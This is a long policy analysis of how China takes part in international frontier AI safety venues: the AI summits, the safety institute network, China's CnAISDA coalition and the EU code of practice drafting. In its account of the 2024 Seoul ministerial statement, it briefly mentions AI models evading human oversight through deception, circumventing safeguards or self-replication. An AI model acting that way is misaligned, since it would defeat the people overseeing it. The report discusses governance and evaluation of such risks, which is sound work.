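# China's access to frontier AI safety venues after the AI summits moved away from safety

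## The AI summits and what it means to have access to a venue

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that the British government began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Britain intended the first summit as a place for governments to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, and it invited both the United States and China. By New Delhi, the official program was mostly about investment, adoption and development. Whether the United States and China lost a place to discuss catastrophic risk depends on how well the summits had served that purpose and on where else the two countries can meet.

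Frontier AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm from advanced AI, such as AI-aided biological or cyber attacks, or loss of human control over AI systems. Governments have used other words for much the same thing, as when ministers in Seoul wrote of "severe risks".

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to Bletchley Park with a delegation of academics, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) reports that former prime minister Liz Truss criticized the invitation, and that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak answered that no serious AI strategy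 could leave out the leading AI powers. Wu shared the opening plenary with Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) reports that Raimondo told the audience "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems", while Wu called for joint work against the unintended harms of frontier models. Wu also defended the open release of AI models and every nation's right to develop AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, took the remark about nations' rights as a reference to American export controls on advanced chips, which Washington had tightened two weeks earlier.

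Both governments signed that day's agreement, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, and the UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The signatories agreed that frontier AI poses particular safety risks, both from deliberate misuse and from systems that act in ways their makers did not intend. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They made modest promises and took on no duty that another government could check. They would identify risks of shared concern, build up the science, and write risk-based policies at home, with plenty of room for "national circumstances".

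The next day, Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of governments and AI companies on testing new models before and after release. The UK government issued the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), which names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The list includes the United States but not China. Wu's ministry told Reuters for *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* that he had attended, although Britain had left him off the participant list and out of the group photograph. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not suit China. The ministry declined to explain why it had not backed the testing agreement. So China joined the general statement but not the practical agreement on testing, even at the summit that people remember as the high point of US–China contact on AI safety.

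The Seoul summit kept that arrangement. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, the organizers reused the Bletchley invitation list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The leaders met by video on May 21, 2024, without China, and adopted the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024). The participants were the same ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they recognized that frontier AI developers have a particular responsibility and supported the work of safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models. An annex on safety science prepared the way for the network of these institutes that ten members founded that November.

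The ministers met in person the following day and produced the most specific text on catastrophic risk in the series, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). It describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by deception, by getting around safeguards, or by copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work out thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would be severe unless its developer mitigated them, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris.

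Twenty-seven countries, including the United States, and the European Union signed. China did not, although the UK government's press release on the outcome, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, notes that Chinese officials, academics, civil society and companies attended in person and joined the day's safety discussions. The UK government's participant list, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes China among the governments and the Chinese Academy of Science, Concordia AI and the technology company Tencent among the organizations, but does not name delegates. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed a separate set of company commitments.

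China missed the leaders' session because it was not invited, but why it stayed off the ministers' statement is harder to establish. British officials gave no reason in their press release. Two Chinese scholars, Li and Li (2024), argued in *Can't leave China out of AI* that China was absent from a different document, the safety institute agreement, because Beijing wanted distance from Western-centered efforts to set global norms. They cited the AI conference it hosts in Shanghai and a resolution it led at the United Nations as evidence that it still cared about safety and governance. But their article ends by demanding that nobody exclude China from norm-setting, so they present China as both staying away by choice and being shut out.

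In Paris the two governments reversed positions. Beijing sent a much more senior figure than before, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, as Xi Jinping's special envoy, and Chinese institutions used the summit to launch CnAISDA, the country's counterpart to the safety institutes. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK (2025), reported that China and around 60 other countries signed the final statement. The United States and Britain did not. The signatories wanted AI to be "human rights-based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", which lists safety as one quality among several. Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* reported that the meeting had sidelined discussion of AI risks. China's signature is therefore weak evidence that it is ready to work on catastrophic risk, and the American refusal is no stronger as evidence that the United States is not.

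China went back to sending a vice minister of science and technology, Chen Jiachang, to the summit in New Delhi. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that his delegation was smaller than the one in Paris and made fewer announcements, and suggests that the clash with Chinese New Year may be part of the reason. *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026) called China "all but absent". Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation and told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

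Both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration anyway. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported 88 endorsing countries and organizations when the declaration came out, and the Indian government magazine New India Samachar later reported 91. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) was easy to endorse because it never mentions frontier AI or uses the word "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its closest reference to safety is a remark that understanding the "potential security aspects" of AI remains important.

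| Summit and text | China's senior delegate | China | United States | Catastrophic risk in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park 2023, declaration | Vice Minister Wu Zhaohui | Signed | Signed | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or loss of control |
| Bletchley Park 2023, testing statement | Wu, present but unlisted | Did not join | Joined | Tests for national security, safety and societal risks |
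| Seoul 2024, leaders' declaration | None (no invitation) | Did not sign | Signed | Responsibility of frontier developers; support for safety institutes |
| Seoul 2024, ministers' statement | No name published | Did not sign | Signed | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight, risk thresholds |
| Paris 2025, final statement | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Signed | Declined | General aim of safe and trustworthy AI |
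| New Delhi 2026, declaration | Vice Minister Chen Jiachang | Endorsed | Endorsed | None |

The United States and China endorsed the same summit text on catastrophic risk only once, on the first day of the first summit. China's name was already missing from the Seoul texts in May 2024, when safety was still first on the agenda, so the summits' later move away from safety cannot explain its absence.

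Within days, experts disagreed about how much China's signature at Bletchley was worth. Drexel told Henshall and Gordon that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together there was missing "the forest for the trees", since the United States had declared something close to economic war on China over chips. He added that American diplomats often complain that Beijing puts its wider contest with Washington ahead of shared problems such as climate. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative disagreed, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons while on bad terms, and that the summits could develop alongside direct talks and smaller groups like the G7. Drexel's doubts have held up well when judged by the joint summit texts, but Trager's argument was about a mix of venues, so the summits alone cannot show whether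 he was right.

### The turn from safety to innovation

The summits' names reflect the move away from safety, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and then the AI Impact Summit. Ministers in Seoul had already placed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. Chinese participants in Paris felt a stronger shift toward development, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events. Some of them expected politicians to now require harder evidence of existential risk from scientists before acting. US Vice President J.D. Vance's attack on European-style regulation shocked others, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed. The hosts also had commercial reasons for the change. India's electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of AI and deep-tech investment over two years, and Perrigo considered the Paris and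 New Delhi summits as much trade fairs as diplomacy. A better argument for the change was that poorer countries want a share of the benefits, and New Delhi was the first summit in the Global South. AI companies' pledges also moved away from safety. In Seoul they promised to define intolerable risks and hold back models that exceeded them, though IAPS says several have yet to produce the safety frameworks they owed. In New Delhi they offered usage statistics and better testing in under-represented languages. These changes did not come from a calmer view of the technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in New Delhi that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away.

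Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, told Perrigo why a summit of this size struggles with safety. Frontier systems are built in the United States and "a little bit in China", he said, so nothing forces a global conversation. If he is right, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, could address safety better in smaller meetings than at a summit of 90 governments. That would work only if China could attend those meetings in a role that allowed it to contribute.

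### Forms of access

A venue here is a standing body, a negotiation or a meeting series in which governments, companies or experts work on a shared question. Access is the role in which a country takes part, and it comes in four forms.

A *member* sits under its own country's name and can accept or refuse what the others propose. China had this standing on the first day at Bletchley Park. A *drafter* helps to write the text, as Liang Zheng, vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, did for New Delhi. According to his institute, I-AIIG (2026), he was the Chinese expert in the working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency, joined several rounds of preparatory consultations, and submitted detailed recommendations on the final documents. An *individual expert* contributes knowledge but cannot commit a government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign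 minister, had this role around the time of the Paris summit, when she discussed the dangers and merits of open-source AI with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (Tsinghua CISS, *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). A country can also be *absent*, as China was from the leaders' session in Seoul.

Diplomats also distinguish between Track 1 talks, which are held between governments, and Track 2 talks, which are held between experts who do not speak for their governments. The meeting of American and Chinese officials on AI in Geneva in May 2024 was Track 1, and the conversation between Fu and Bengio is a small example of Track 2. The two can overlap. Wang Jingyu, a researcher at Liang's institute, traveled to New Delhi as an expert member of the official Chinese delegation. While there, he attended a dialogue on frontier AI safety science organized by AI Safety Connect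 and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He could not have promised anything on Beijing's behalf there, but he was well placed to tell officials what he had heard.

A government can also have access to a venue without agreeing to what comes out of it. Wu attended the testing session at Bletchley, but his government did not back the session's outcome. The United States was a full participant in Paris and declined to sign the summit statement.

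### Four questions for every venue

The same four questions apply to each of the venues that took up the work.

1. **Are both governments present?** If only one is, the other may still borrow its methods or read its reports, but the two cannot bargain there.
2. **In what capacity?** An official who can commit a ministry and a professor who attends out of interest are both "Chinese participation", and much of the confusion about China's role comes from counting them alike.
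3. **Is catastrophic risk on the agenda?** The official agenda and outcome are what count. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, an organization that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that people in New Delhi had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever". None of it reached the official outcome, so no government has to answer for it.
4. **Does the venue produce anything the two sides must act on or can use?** A duty to report an accident would be something they must act on. A shared testing method or a direct line between officials would be something they can use. The summits created no duties, but the process around them did yield one usable thing, the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Its interim version came out for the Seoul summit, and a government can draw on its findings whether or not it signed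 anything there.

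## The safety institute network and China's counterpart body

After Bletchley Park, governments gave much of the technical work on testing AI models to specialists, who now meet in the safety institute network. The network includes the United States but not China. China launched a counterpart body, CnAISDA, in February 2025 to deal with safety institutes abroad, but as of July 2026 the network still had only its original ten members.

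### How the network got its ten members

The network grew out of the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration. China was not invited to the leaders' session, so it did not sign. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the signatories hoped to speed up the science of AI safety and make the institutes' work compatible. They suggested ways the institutes might work together, such as coordinating research and jointly developing tests, but set no specific goals or voting rules.

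The network's members differ slightly from the countries that signed in Seoul. Germany and Italy signed but take part only through the European Union, while Kenya joined without having signed. Raimondo and Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, confirmed the members that September. Countries could also join without a working institute. Weeks before the first meeting, CSIS found that Kenya and Australia had yet to say whether they would create one.

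DigiChina suggested that China missed out on the network at least partly because it had no safety institute. It also relayed observers' guesses that Chinese bureaucracy was slow, that the organizers wanted only like-minded partners, or that officials in Beijing feared announcing an institute and then getting no invitation. The missing institute looks like the weakest of these explanations, since Kenya had no institute either and the organizers still gave it a seat.

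Specialists from the ten members met in San Francisco on November 21, 2024, and launched the network with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Raimondo had hinted beforehand that she would invite Chinese scientists, according to *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), an IAPS commentary by Adan, Guest and Araujo. DigiChina reports that people from Chinese institutions joined some of the meetings. They came as individual experts and had no part in the network's decisions.

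The network's founding texts contain no rule on admission. Just before the San Francisco meeting, Adan and colleagues observed that the network had no formal procedure for deciding who was eligible, or for deciding anything else, and they considered it more a gathering than an organization. CSIS described consensus as its default, with members free to opt in to particular projects. Signatories of the Mission Statement promised to engage countries in every region and at every level of development, but they did not explain how a country could become a member.

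The American announcement called the ten the "initial" members, which suggested that more would follow, but none had by July 2026. The network has no rule for admitting members, so a new country presumably joins when the existing members agree, and a firm American objection would probably be enough to keep China out. China also cannot claim to have met the criteria for joining, because there are none. But if the members changed their minds, they could admit China without amending any rules.

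### A new name and a British coordinator

The United States was the network's first chair, and the American and British institutes shared the organizing work. That arrangement became uncertain after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The American institute's founding director resigned, and in June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of its functions. Britain had already renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The network's funding was also in doubt. Washington had committed $11 million, including $3.8 million through the US Agency for International Development, which the new administration had largely dismantled, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer, Elmgren and Guest.

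In December 2025, after the AI summits had moved away from safety, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped the word from its name. Its members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator, and the United States remained a member. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a refocusing on long-term priorities. In it, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says the network's mission is to build trust in AI.

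The network has dropped the word "safety" from its name, and officials now talk more about public trust and the adoption of AI. In 2024 its members wrote about understanding the risks of advanced AI and minimizing harm. The work has changed less than the language, because testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack requires much the same methods as testing whether it can do an accountant's job. Catastrophic risk remains one of the things members may want to measure. But the network's published guidance does not address the question ministers raised in Seoul of how much risk is too much. Adan and colleagues had advised the network to leave that question alone, arguing that it depends more on values than on evidence.

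### What the members do together

In the Mission Statement, the members chose four areas of work: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, developing common practices for testing it, agreeing on how to interpret the results, and helping other countries take part in the science. They said the testing work might include joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations. Each of the four promises includes the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so each institute decides for itself what to share.

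Joint tests are useful because an evaluation depends heavily on the evaluator's choices. An institute must first decide what it wants to know and pick a relevant test. It then tries different prompts, settings and tools to get the model to show what it can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails a biology test after little effort at elicitation may pass after a thorough attempt. Finally, the institute scores the answers and works out how much confidence the scores deserve. Two institutes that make these choices differently can reach different conclusions about whether the same model is dangerous.

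Much of what the members agreed in San Diego concerns those choices. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists the points of agreement. Evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they run it, and decide whether to measure the model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They should describe their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work, read transcripts to catch faults, and report how uncertain their results are. They should also consider several languages, since safeguards that work in one may fail in another.

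The members disagreed on other questions or had no answer yet. They had not settled whether all evaluators should start from a risk model, as some do. A risk model explains how the capability being measured could lead to real harm. Most existing methods test only the model, and the members could not say how best to test a whole AI system, including its tools and software. They also left open how much evaluators should publish about tests for worrying capabilities.

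The network met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning. By then it had completed its first best-practice document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes. The document is mainly for third-party evaluators, who test models from outside government and the AI companies. It covers how to set objectives and choose benchmarks, make results comparable, improve elicitation in repeated rounds, keep logs, and fix common faults. Although Britain coordinates the network, the document builds on earlier guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The members plan to write further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

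Individual institutes took up the open questions from San Diego in separate articles. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, and France's wrote about setting priorities when money and time are short. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, with an exception it called selective disclosure: evaluators should withhold chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber test data, along with details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Publishing this material could help someone misuse a model, and it could also spoil the test, because developers might train future models on the questions.

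### What China misses as a non-member

The best-practice document is public, and Chinese laboratories can also use tools that members release. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, did so in 2025. It used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, to test Chinese and foreign models for frontier risks, according to the AI Frontiers article *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the researchers who wrote the Carnegie paper.

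China has no say in the network's methods. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* records that some Chinese participants thought the Biden administration had used the network to standardize model testing within the West and so create a regulatory framework without China. Some Chinese experts feared that Beijing would respond with its own standards and that AI governance would split into blocs, as internet and data governance had. The network cannot regulate anyone, so "regulatory framework" overstates what it was in early 2025, but the worry about standards is reasonable. CSIS hoped that the network's shared definitions would spread into national rules and reduce barriers to trade, and it urged Washington to use its seat to influence how the EU AI Office, which regulates frontier developers, approaches safety.

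China also misses the joint tests, any results that members share, and the material that Canada's institute would keep out of public reports. It is hard to know how much of this the ten members share. Adan and colleagues advised against sharing the most sensitive items across the whole network, including early access to unreleased models. AI companies grant that access mainly to the American and British institutes, partly because those two governments have some power over them, and a company might be less willing to cooperate if it knew eight more institutions would see the results. So Kenya, as a full member, may not receive much more than China does on the most dangerous capabilities. Unlike China's specialists, though, Kenya's get to know their counterparts and help write the guidance.

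### How China built a counterpart

Chinese scientists had discussed catastrophic risk for years before anyone proposed a national institute. The idea gained support in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute. Singer and colleagues report that several Chinese speakers on a panel there responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for an AI safety supervision and regulation system. The party did not specify which risks it meant, but some observers took the call as a sign that a national institute was coming.

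Several groups then competed to become that institute. New bodies appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and more than one website claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a Chinese safety research network, roughly equivalent to a safety institute. Zeng also came to lead the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which acts as a safety institute for the city. Official confirmation of a national body came only at the Paris summit in February 2025.

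CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions rather than a new agency. They are Tsinghua University, Peking University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and two organizations under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. One of the two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a think tank that already evaluates AI models. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), mostly serves industry and has little connection to AI safety. Singer and colleagues guessed that CCID was included to provide administrative support or to represent economic development interests among the safety specialists.

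This form meant the government did not have to choose one of the competing groups, but it still left some of them out. Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member, although Zeng is listed among CnAISDA's experts.

The coalition's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order and uses "network" instead of "association". Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders may have preferred "association" in English to avoid confusion with the international network, and that they stressed safety to foreign audiences while keeping development first at home. DigiChina points out that the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, can also mean security. Chinese institutions have used it for years for concerns that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

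### Who speaks for CnAISDA, and with what authority

The coalition's greatest strength is its people. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and has warned publicly that humanity could be "eliminated" if it does nothing about advanced AI. Xue Lan, who leads I-AIIG at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA in Paris as the equivalent of other countries' safety institutes, although the coalition's website did not list her. The site named ten experts but did not explain their roles or name a director. Tsinghua supplied the coalition's address and telephone number.

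CnAISDA's relation to the government is less clear. Fu wrote that it had government support. Tsinghua made the same claim in I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), and added that the body would represent the Chinese side in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. According to AI Frontiers, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful planning ministry, later publicly confirmed the government's backing. But none of these statements identifies a ministry that directs CnAISDA or explains whether the coalition can promise anything on the government's behalf.

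Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA's main function was to represent China abroad. It was not set up to test frontier models itself, and they found no separate staff, research teams or budget. The British institute, by comparison, had started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Geopolitechs was harsher, describing CnAISDA as a loose list of institutions with no executive body and saying its importance would remain doubtful until it had an agenda and resources. Both accounts date from the first half of 2025, but the same Carnegie researchers still found no dedicated staff or budget later that year.

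CnAISDA's stated aims were more ambitious. The document it presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce, proposes the United Nations as the central forum for AI governance and gives safety institutes an active part in discussing common risks. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, for early warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and for the ability to stop dangerous models from spreading. This is more direct than the network's Mission Statement, which refers only to "potential global risks". It also went against the trend of the time, as neither France nor India discussed the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI when they announced their institutes in January 2025.

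CnAISDA had no means of setting a threshold or stopping a model, so a cynical reading is that the strong language committed it to nothing. Singer and colleagues have a more mixed view. They believe that the experts are sincere about catastrophic risk and that the government supported them mostly because it wanted a part in international discussions. If so, CnAISDA's influence depends on whether its experts can bring what they learn abroad into Chinese policy. The Carnegie paper cites encouraging statements from Chinese leaders in 2025, but no rule that CnAISDA had brought about.

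### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, CnAISDA held panels with foreign experts on topics such as the technical verification of AI agreements. It also reissued a set of safety commitments that China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry group linked to CAICT, had published in December 2024. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed the original version, which closely resembled the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The new version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek, the country's best-known developer at the time, did not sign it. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had yet fulfilled them.

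The coalition's activity in 2026 was mostly meetings. In March its experts joined a discussion at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a group that works on frontier AI governance. I-AIIG (2026) reports that the visitors presented research on possible international agreements to address extreme AI risks and on ways to verify compliance. Nobody announced an agreement or a joint project.

On the evening of July 18, 2026, during the World AI Conference, CnAISDA organized a larger closed-door meeting on how to evaluate frontier AI and set standards for it. More than 70 people came. According to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), they included science officials from foreign embassies, as well as conference delegates from the United States, Britain, Singapore and South Korea, all members of the safety institute network. Yao named misuse,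 loss of control during long tasks, and the erosion of human thinking as the main risks of frontier AI, and presented Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation. The participants then discussed whether countries could recognize one another's safety standards and what role safety institutes should play.

These are very close to the questions the network was discussing in Seoul that month. The evening shows that CnAISDA can attract people from member countries. It doesn't show that their governments have accepted CnAISDA as a counterpart, because I-AIIG did not name the foreign guests or say whether any of them worked for a safety institute. I-AIIG also reported no decisions or shared tests. It said that CnAISDA would continue research on frontier AI safety evaluation, which sounds more ambitious than CnAISDA's role in 2025, but it described the coalition as a platform for dialogue and listed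 the same eight institutions as at the launch.

Individual institutions still do the model testing in China. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first round of safety and security assessments of 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, published a framework for managing frontier risks. The two also published test results for Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers considered this a large step forward for China, though still well behind American and British work.

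Some of China's international work on frontier risk does not pass through CnAISDA. On March 20, 2026, Zeng chaired a symposium in Beijing on frontier AI and its safety risks for a committee of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led technology forum. More than 50 experts from around the world discussed a planned report on understanding and governing those risks, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Zeng's own Beijing institute co-organized the wider program. A foreign government trying to follow Chinese thinking on catastrophic risk would need contacts well beyond CnAISDA.

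Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society, thinks foreigners have misunderstood this arrangement by looking for a single Chinese safety institute. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Graylin and other colleagues, he says that Shanghai builds the systems for testing models while Beijing works out which risks to test for and why. He sees this division of labor as typical of China's approach to strategic technologies and thinks it has matured quickly. But he also sees a serious gap. Shanghai AI Laboratory develops its own frontier models, which makes it an awkward judge of its competitors, and there is little public evidence that it can legally demand access to their unreleased models.

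### Whether the network should admit China

The most serious objection to Chinese membership is that sensitive test methods would leak. To learn whether a model could help build a weapon, an institute has to bring out the model's best performance, and the same techniques could help a rival get better performance from its own systems. Test results can be sensitive too, because a detailed report on what a model can do in a cyberattack is useful to an attacker. Because of these risks, Adan and colleagues suggested that only institutes with existing intelligence-sharing ties should exchange methods for testing national security risks.

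That advice also partly answers the objection, because if the most dangerous material should not circulate among all ten members anyway, keeping China out of the network does little to protect it. Adan and colleagues listed other information that institutes could share at very low risk, such as which models to test, what software to use, and what counts as an AI incident. The Seoul guidance is of this kind and is already public. The objection is therefore stronger against giving China everything that members share than against giving it a seat. Members might still speak less freely with Chinese officials in the room, and companies might cooperate less with an institute that meets with those officials.

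Another objection was that nobody knew which Chinese body to admit. Before CnAISDA existed, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* recommended five organizations for different purposes: CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory for evaluations, a committee of the national standards body for standards, and I-AIIG and BAAI for international cooperation. CnAISDA now brings together all of them except the standards committee. Having several members should not disqualify it, since Canada and France also divide the work among several institutions and both belong to the network.

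CnAISDA's lack of authority is a better reason for doubt. Members are supposed to contribute test results or expertise, but CnAISDA has no testers of its own and no known power to make its eight institutions share theirs. American law adds a complication, because in March 2025 the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which bars American organizations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Talking to BAAI remains legal, but AI Frontiers expected the listing to discourage it, because the line between technical discussion and technology transfer is not entirely clear.

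Members may also doubt that Chinese officials mean the same thing by safety. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the 2026 Shanghai conference for the Asia Society, heard from people close to the regulators that safety mainly meant security and control of information. Few of the AI companies he met prioritised the risk of losing control of AI. In the same collection, Graylin and colleagues set out the sceptical argument that shared standards could give legitimacy to Chinese rules on political content. Triolo, at the same conference, saw Chinese thinking move toward catastrophic risk. Both may be right, since Triolo dealt mostly with safety specialists, while Graylin also dealt with companies and people close to the regulators. CnAISDA's experts would probably fit in well at a network meeting, but whether they could speak for China's AI regulators is much less certain.

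Supporters of admitting China usually begin by arguing that the network needs to cover Chinese models, since a dangerous model could come from a Chinese company as easily as from an American one, and its effects would cross borders. They also argue that the network cannot claim to set international practice if one of the two leading AI powers has no part in writing it. Adan and colleagues argued that a broader membership would make the network more legitimate, bring in more resources, and help it notice risks that a narrower group might miss. CSIS also favored opening the network to more countries, provided that they had enough expertise to contribute, a condition China could meet more easily than several of the founders.

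The coverage argument is weaker than it first appears, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone can download and run them, so the ten members can test them without Beijing's help. They cannot do this before release, when a warning would be most useful, or with closed models. This gap may grow, since press reports in July 2026 said that the Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to the country's most capable models, including unreleased ones. However, laboratory leaders told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to stop releasing weights. Admitting CnAISDA would not close the gap by itself, because it cannot order a Chinese company to hand over an unreleased model. Membership would give China more influence over testing methods, but might not give the other members more information about Chinese AI.

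### Partial membership and contact outside the network

Adan and colleagues proposed a way between full membership and none. Their plan had three tiers, with voting rights only for the highest.

| Tier | Rights | Possible Chinese participant |
|---|---|---|
| Core member | Votes, leads working groups, sees all shared resources | None proposed |
| Associate member | Joins working groups, sees some resources, observes decisions | The Chinese government |
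| Observer | Gives expert input to particular projects | Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT, I-AIIG or individual scientists |

Associate status would resemble China's partial access at Bletchley Park. Observer status would be closer to what Chinese experts had in San Francisco, but with a regular place in the work. Adan and colleagues also recommended short, fixed-term projects, such as writing a single test together. If one went badly, members could let it finish and not repeat it. The plan addresses most of the concern about leaks because core members would choose what each tier could see. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept a lower rank than Kenya, especially after Chinese experts complained that the network was meant to exclude them.

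The network has not announced any such tiers. It has invited companies and civil society groups to meetings, as it did in Seoul, and its members could invite Chinese specialists in the same way without first deciding whether to admit China.

Individual institutes can also deal with China directly. Singer and colleagues report that the British institute has contacted Chinese organizations and that Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Washington and Beijing can compare testing practice in their own talks without involving the network's other nine members. Such contacts need no consensus and let each government decide what to reveal. But a method that Singapore and BAAI develop together becomes common practice only if the other members adopt it, and the Chinese specialists who helped develop it would not be at the network's meetings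 to argue for it.

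## The EU code of practice and Chinese AI developers

The safety institute network can only advise AI developers, but the European Union, one of its members, can also regulate them. The EU's AI Act sets binding rules for any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, and the EU code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting those rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on July 10, 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The American and Chinese governments are not part of this process, so they cannot use it to bargain. But if American and Chinese developers both followed the code, they would follow the same rules on catastrophic risk.

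### Who wrote the code

In July 2024, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, invited applications to help draft the code. Nearly 1,000 people attended the first online meeting that September, according to the Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). By the end of the drafting, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

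Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it, and how a company should organize itself to manage it. Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on reducing risk. In each round, the experts wrote a draft, participants commented on it in meetings or in writing, and the experts revised it.

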